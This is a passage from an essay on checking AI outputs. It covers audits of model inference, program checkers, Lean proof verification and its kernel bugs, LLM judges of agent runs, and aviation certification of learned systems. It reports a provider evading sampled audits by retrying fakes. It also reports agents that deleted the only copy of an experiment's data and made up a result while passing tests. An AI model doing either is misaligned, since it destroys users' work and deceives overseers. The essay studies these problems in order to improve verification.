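A full proof also relies on random checks, but it catches even a single error almost every time. In the sumcheck example, changing the sum from 23 to 24 made the formula wrong at nearly every x. When an auditor samples layers instead, an error in one layer shows up only if the auditor checks that layer.

Who chooses the sample also matters more. If software computed the choice from the provider's own commitments, the provider could fake a layer, see which layers were chosen, and start again if the fake was among them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. Even if the auditor checked 72 of 80 layers, the provider would need only about ten attempts on average. Lim and Yong conclude that the random choice has to come from outside, after someone has recorded a single set of commitments for that request. The provider might still refuse to continue if the choice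 includes the faked layer, so the auditor also has to track refusals.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, adding less than 1 per cent to the provider's work. The provider commits to its activations and later opens those of layers selected for their influence on the output. Opening them shows that the provider committed to these values, but doesn't by itself show that the model produced them.

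### A proved run can still be wrong

A proof connects an answer to a commitment, so the user needs to know what the commitment stands for. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them. Lim and Yong point out that a closed model's commitment identifies particular weights but doesn't link them to the product name on the website. A company could commit to a cheap model and sell it under the name of an expensive one. The proofs would be more useful if an independent institute tested the committed model, because users could then confirm that the tested model is the one that answered them.

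Proving which computation was run does not show that its answer is correct. When Lim and Yong first converted a small model, TinyLlama, to whole numbers, they kept too few digits in its main activations and it wrote nonsense. A valid proof could still have confirmed that the converted model produced that output. Similarly, if a model answers 85 to 36 + 59, its provider can prove every step of the run even though the correct answer is 95.

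## Is it enough to check the answer?

A user can check the output instead of asking for proof of which computation ran. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with a single multiplication, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. The user doesn't need to trust the computation that found the factors, because they rely only on the multiplication.

### Answers that come with evidence

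Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced "program checkers" in 1989. A checker is a program that can run an untrusted program as often as it needs to but can't look inside it. The checker almost always accepts an answer if the untrusted program is right on every input, and almost always rejects an answer that is wrong.

In one of their examples, an untrusted program must decide whether two networks of points joined by lines have the same pattern under different labels. If the program answers "no", the checker picks one of the two networks by flipping a coin, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result has the same pattern as the first network. If the two patterns differ, a correct program's reply reveals which network the coin picked. If they are the same, the relabelled copy gives no information about the coin flip, so the reply matches it only half the time.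 The chance that a wrong "no" passes 20 rounds is therefore less than one in a million.

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by producing a certificate along with its answer. Ross McConnell and colleagues surveyed such algorithms in 2011. For the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, the answer is 12 and the certificate can be the numbers 1 and −2, because

84 × 1 + 36 × (−2) = 12

The checker confirms this sum and that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 84 and 36 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12. The check doesn't depend on Euclid's method or on whether the program used it.

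A check like this supports the claim about the answer but not the claim about the function. A program that gets half of its divisors wrong is safe to use with the checker, though it will often leave the user without an answer.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices A and B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check a claimed product C. The checker picks a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about three million steps, so 20 trials take about 60 million.

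In a small example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone claims that the last entry is 51. There are four possible lists r.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | error missed |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | error missed |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | error found |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | error found |

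Each trial misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices are. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j of some row, and we have chosen every number in r except the j-th. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in this row by the size of the error, which isn't zero, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The chance that 20 independent trials all miss the error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

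This bound holds for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, even one designed by an adversary who didn't know r beforehand. Error bounds from random testing depend on how closely the test inputs resemble the ones people will use. Freivalds's test avoids that problem because it randomizes the check instead of the inputs. But it needs exact arithmetic, since rounding can make the two sides differ even when C is as accurate as the machine allows.

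### A proof checker that ignores the author

Formal proofs extend this approach to any theorem that can be stated precisely and proved. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). A proof term records what justifies each step. For example, one step might combine "n is even" with "if n is even, then n² is even" to conclude that n² is even. The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the two premises, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

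Duede and Davey hold that a theorem checked this way counts as mathematical knowledge even when the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

A checker also lets a model keep trying until it succeeds, so a less reliable model may just need more tries. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must get through four stages to produce a verified program. If each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the model needs 4/δ tries on average, or 40 when δ is 0.1. The paper's more than 90,000 trials were simulations that assumed this success rate, so they provide little evidence about real models. If a model makes the same mistake every time, δ is zero and more tries won't help.

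Models can now write some programs together with proofs that they are correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The proof is about the function computed by the program the AI wrote, and the AI's own weights remain as opaque as before.

### What a checked proof rests on

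In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's proof-checking kernel catches. None of the three had Lean code.

But the kernel's verdict is only as good as its trusted base, which has four main parts:

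- the kernel, along with the compiler and hardware that run it;
- the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof;
- the definitions of the terms in the theorem;
- the match between the formal statement and the one people had in mind.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel wrongly accepted it. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve the current number N when it is even and replace it with 3N + 1 when it is odd. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel had skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove anything. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers published a fix for the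 kernel bug an hour after receiving a report of it.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two bugs, one of which developers had already fixed. A search using an OpenAI model specialised in security then found several more mistakes in the kernel, and a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. This is decent evidence that a second checker helps, although people found those bugs by looking for them, not because a false theorem had fooled anyone.

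Such bugs are more worrying when AI writes the proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a bug in Coq was very unlikely to let a bad proof through by accident, but a model that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug without anyone intending it to. Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. De Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof assumes a form of set theory is consistent, and that the compiler and the runtime, the software that supports a program while it runs, could still contain bugs. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a bug in the runtime that let a 156-byte ZIP file make a Lean program reserve 23 bytes of memory and then try to read an enormous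 amount of data into them.

The axioms are easier to check, because Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. The list shows whether a proof assumes its conclusion as an axiom or uses "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

### Proving a different theorem

Xena Project gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

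An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. In a post about the proof, the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence against mistakes that make a statement false. For example, if a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. But a proof doesn't help rule out mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove, like the typo n < 0 that let Coq prove anything.

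Sometimes a paper's Lean code proves something other than its main theorem. The Xena Project counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code (about 40 per cent of the papers), and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed the code proved more.

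Such mismatches also occur on a much smaller scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled and eight theorems listed an additional axiom.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds if it finds any proof that Lean accepts, so it can repair or replace a faulty argument along the way. They say OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has this kind of mismatch. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem,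 but it doesn't show that the written argument works, just as a correct sum doesn't show that a model carried the 1.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No computer program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but people can still check a particular translation.

Even when the translation is faithful, the proof may settle a question that people cared less about. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a carefully designed outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official prize problem allows such a force, but most experts had been thinking of the version without one. Three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method could never work without the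 force. No proof checker could have detected this mismatch, because the theorem met its specification.

People had to study the argument to find out how far it reached, which gives some support to a complaint that 25 Fields Medal winners made in September. They wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding and proof have changed before, and that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what AI produces. The two sides disagree about what else mathematicians should want from a proof, but neither gives a reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked.

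Checking can also take a lot of computing resources. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. The blogger ran out of memory when trying to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A guarantee for each answer

In 2024 Noga Amit and colleagues proposed "self-proving models", which learn to convince a fixed checking program that their answers are correct. They trained a small network to do this for greatest common divisors. Their proposal is based on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it. Soundness has to hold for every prover, including a dishonest one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that for a self-proving model, only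 the rate at which it convinces the verifier is an average over inputs.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 divisor questions and gets 990 right. A user who knows only this success rate can't tell which ten answers are wrong. If the model also produces a certificate for each answer, and the checker accepts 950 of them, the user knows that those 950 answers are correct. The other 50 are the ten wrong answers and 40 correct ones with faulty certificates.

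This also removes reliabilism's reference-class problem. The guarantee covers each accepted answer separately, so a patient with a rare condition doesn't have to ask whether an answer belongs to a reliable group. Rejected answers might still be concentrated among such patients, so the system could be less useful to them without misleading them.

When a check involves chance, many of the claims it accepts can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose a verifier accepts every true claim, and accepts each false one with probability 1 per cent. If it receives 9,900 false claims and 100 true ones, it will accept about 99 false ones, so roughly half of the claims it accepts will be false. This hardly matters when the error rate is at most one in a million, as it is after 20 rounds of Freivalds's test.

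Zhang and colleagues ask whether a person could act as the verifier. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and at least one conflict, checking a requirement at random finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, regardless of any argument in the model's output. This check is weak when J is large. Freivalds's test is much stronger because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of the possible lists r.

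People also make mistakes when they check. If an organiser carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time and rejects a schedule after one failed check, a good schedule passes all 20 checks only about 67 per cent of the time. Adding checks protects against false claims but also causes people to reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still work better than one large check for the same total effort, if the small ones are sufficiently easier to do. In their example, they assumed how difficult the checks were instead of measuring it.

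*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies related theory to AI safety. It uses "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. As with the other methods, someone first has to define precisely which claims are true.

### When the checker is another model

Nobody has an exact check for a summary of a letter, or for much else that people ask language models to write. Even precise questions may have only a partial check. One can easily confirm that a delivery route visits all 50 towns, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that no shorter route exists. Developers therefore often ask another language model to judge the result.

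Such a judge can be useful, but it doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model near the limit of its competence may accept flawed arguments or reject good ones, so the paper measures how well the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones instead of claiming soundness. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations on difficult exam questions, answers that a model judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

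Long tasks are even harder to check. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in which AI agents fixed software, operated a computer or analysed scientific data. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, and the researchers then asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find it. The highest accuracy was 26.8 per cent on software runs and 32.3 per cent on computer-use runs. Larger models did no better, and accuracy fell as runs got longer.

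These scores are well above chance, since a random guess in a run of 30 steps would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Finding the exact step is hard, and the human annotators didn't always agree on it. Newer models may do better. But the judges also had trouble with the easier task of telling whether a run had failed at all. Some flagged too many good runs as failures, and others missed real failures.

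Checking only the final result would not have been enough either, because a specification of the final output doesn't cover the actions a system takes along the way. In one run that passed its tests, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. In another such run, the agent made up a result instead of computing it.

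Rahman and colleagues also trained a small verifier, Scout, which found first mistakes more accurately than the six large models. When Scout chose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate on a set of computer tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. So a verifier can improve the average considerably without being sound. But someone who receives one of the chosen attempts still has to treat it as the output of a process that is usually right, and that may be less reliable for some subgroups or in unfamiliar cases. As with voting, adding more judges helps only if they don't all make the same errors.

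A judge is most useful when a simpler check can confirm its verdict. If it reports that an agent deleted a folder, anyone can look at the command. If it reports a bug, it can supply an input that makes the program fail. A report that nothing went wrong comes with no such evidence, so its value depends on how often the judge misses failures in similar runs.

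## What evidence do safety standards accept?

A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied this principle to AI tools in a September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities. But a pilot who hears a collision warning has seconds to act and can't check it first. Regulators therefore want evidence about such software before it is used in flight, and aviation standards specify that evidence in unusual detail.

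### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept for software on aircraft. It has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software that can't affect safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

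Suppose a warning light must come on when a tank holds less than 500 kilograms of fuel. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, link each to the code that implements it, and write tests for values such as 499, 500 and 501. The links run in both directions, so every requirement has code and tests, and every piece of code is there to meet a requirement.

Engineers also measure which code the tests executed. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If no test executes a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

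Measuring which lines of code the tests execute would probably catch a conventional program that computes quus. The program could pass every test on numbers below 57, but the measurement would show that no test had executed the line that returns 5, and nobody would find a requirement for that line.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that engineers can't link trained weights to requirements because people can't interpret the weights. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

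### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which it began developing with the company Daedalean in 2020. This approach moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean turned this into a W by adding steps for managing the data, training the model, verifying the training, and verifying the model again once it is installed.

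The second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), sets out objectives for developers. EASA describes them as a first usable set and not as definitive guidance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, they call for four main kinds of evidence:

- **Data.** Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data are accurate, correctly labelled and complete enough to represent those conditions.
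- **Training.** They document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights. If they want to rely on the training software as evidence, they must also qualify that software.
- **Generalisation.** They measure performance on independent data and give a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. They also test how it responds to noise and small changes.
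- **Deployment.** They show that converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. If the computer changes later, they have to reassess which evidence still holds.

A simple limit of the third kind comes from statistics. If a model gets a share e of n independent test cases wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is no more than

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

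At 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 test cases and about 0.12 points with a million. Like the 3/n limit, this one holds only if the test cases represent the inputs in flight, which is why the evidence about data matters so much.

EASA leaves developers to decide how to meet many of these objectives. It commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods, and has published the results on representative data, generalisation and robustness. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

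The guidance also calls for explainability, which means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. This is much less than knowing the procedure the system follows. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's aim of opening the black box "as much as practicable". Under the later guidance, developers can use heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and they add other safety measures where they can't fully understand the model's logic.

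### Where the rules stand

None of this was binding law by late 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

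Industry is drafting a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, gave a publication target of June 2026. When the slides were written, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

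The first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It will go no higher than level C because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA's initial policy also excludes those two levels.

Meanwhile, regulators decide case by case. Collins Aerospace, which employs a co-author of Bezzecchi's paper, replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

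### A collision-avoidance table becomes a network

The ACAS Xu networks belong to a family of collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A network can store nearly the same advice in much less space.

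The study used two simplified, open-source versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The turning system receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, the time until the closest approach, and the previous advice. It chooses among five outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Here the table serves as the specification. The engineers train a network on it, test the network on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small second table. In flight, the software looks in the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. Together, the network and second table matched every entry in the original table. They were almost a thousand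 times smaller than the original for turning and more than ten times smaller for climbing and descending.

But the entries form a grid, and real distances and angles fall between its points. An earlier team divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed the check went into the second table. That proof covered continuous ranges, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues checked many more cases, all of them at grid points.

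Showing that a network agrees with the table also doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) uses limits on a network's outputs and on how the aircraft can move to work out every way an encounter could unfold. Some networks were provably safe under these assumptions, but allowing the aircraft to move more freely could lead to unsafe encounters.

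| Evidence | In this example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The complete table, with its range and spacing | Function, by fixing which inputs the comparison covers |
| Training | Records of the settings and software used | None directly; they help engineers trace a fault |
| Generalisation | A comparison at every grid point, with mistakes stored | Function, at every grid point |
| Robustness | Proofs for the boxes between grid points | Function, within those boxes |
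| Deployment | The comparison repeated on the flight computer | Function, for the installed version |
| Version control and flight recordings | The identity of the installed weights and a log of inputs and outputs | Run |
| Explainability | Information about which inputs influence the advice | Mechanism, but only weakly |

The claim about a particular piece of advice follows from the function and run claims together, so nobody needs to know how the network reaches its advice. But this case is unusually favourable, and even here the claims may not be enough for approval. Wrong advice could cause a collision, so a real system could well fall into one of the levels that EASA currently excludes.

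Runway detection is harder to verify because no table lists the right answer for every possible picture of a runway. EASA's concept paper includes an example of this kind, Daedalean's system for guiding landings with a camera. Developers have to collect pictures in different light and weather, have people label them, and argue that the collection resembles what the camera will see. The resulting function claim is that the system is right on some share of inputs, so a type of runway missing from the collection could go unnoticed.

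### Outside aviation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it from attacks such as tampering with the training data. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require anyone to know the system's internal procedure.

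Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In aviation, the requirements take effect through the sector's own rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

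The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess whether a neural network is robust. The first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, for example to prove that an output stays the same throughout a range of inputs. An assessor can use the series to state and check a claim about the function a network computes, but has to decide separately how much robustness a particular use needs. The series doesn't require the assessor to know how the network computes that function.

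### Does a good process make a good network?

The draft of ED-324 includes verification of the trained model, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. Developers can document their data and training perfectly and still produce a network that fails. The FAA wants requirements for properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the intended conditions.

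Defenders of the draft can reply that conventional software assurance is also largely about process. Many of DO-178C's objectives concern plans, reviews and records, and engineers don't have to measure a failure rate, since testing couldn't show one as low as one in a billion. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a low-criticality learned system can meet all the objectives of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how people develop it. The restriction to low criticality matters because DO-178C requires little evidence about the code at low levels. At level D, engineers don't have to trace the code to detailed requirements or measure how much of it their tests execute.

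The reply is weaker at higher levels. The conventional process produces links from requirements to code that another engineer can inspect and use to argue that the program is correct. Training records show where the weights came from, but nobody can use them to work out what the network will do on a new input. Most of the evidence about the function therefore has to come from examining the finished network. The collision-avoidance example is an extreme case, because its guarantee at the grid points doesn't depend on the training, and a badly trained network would only need a larger table of exceptions.
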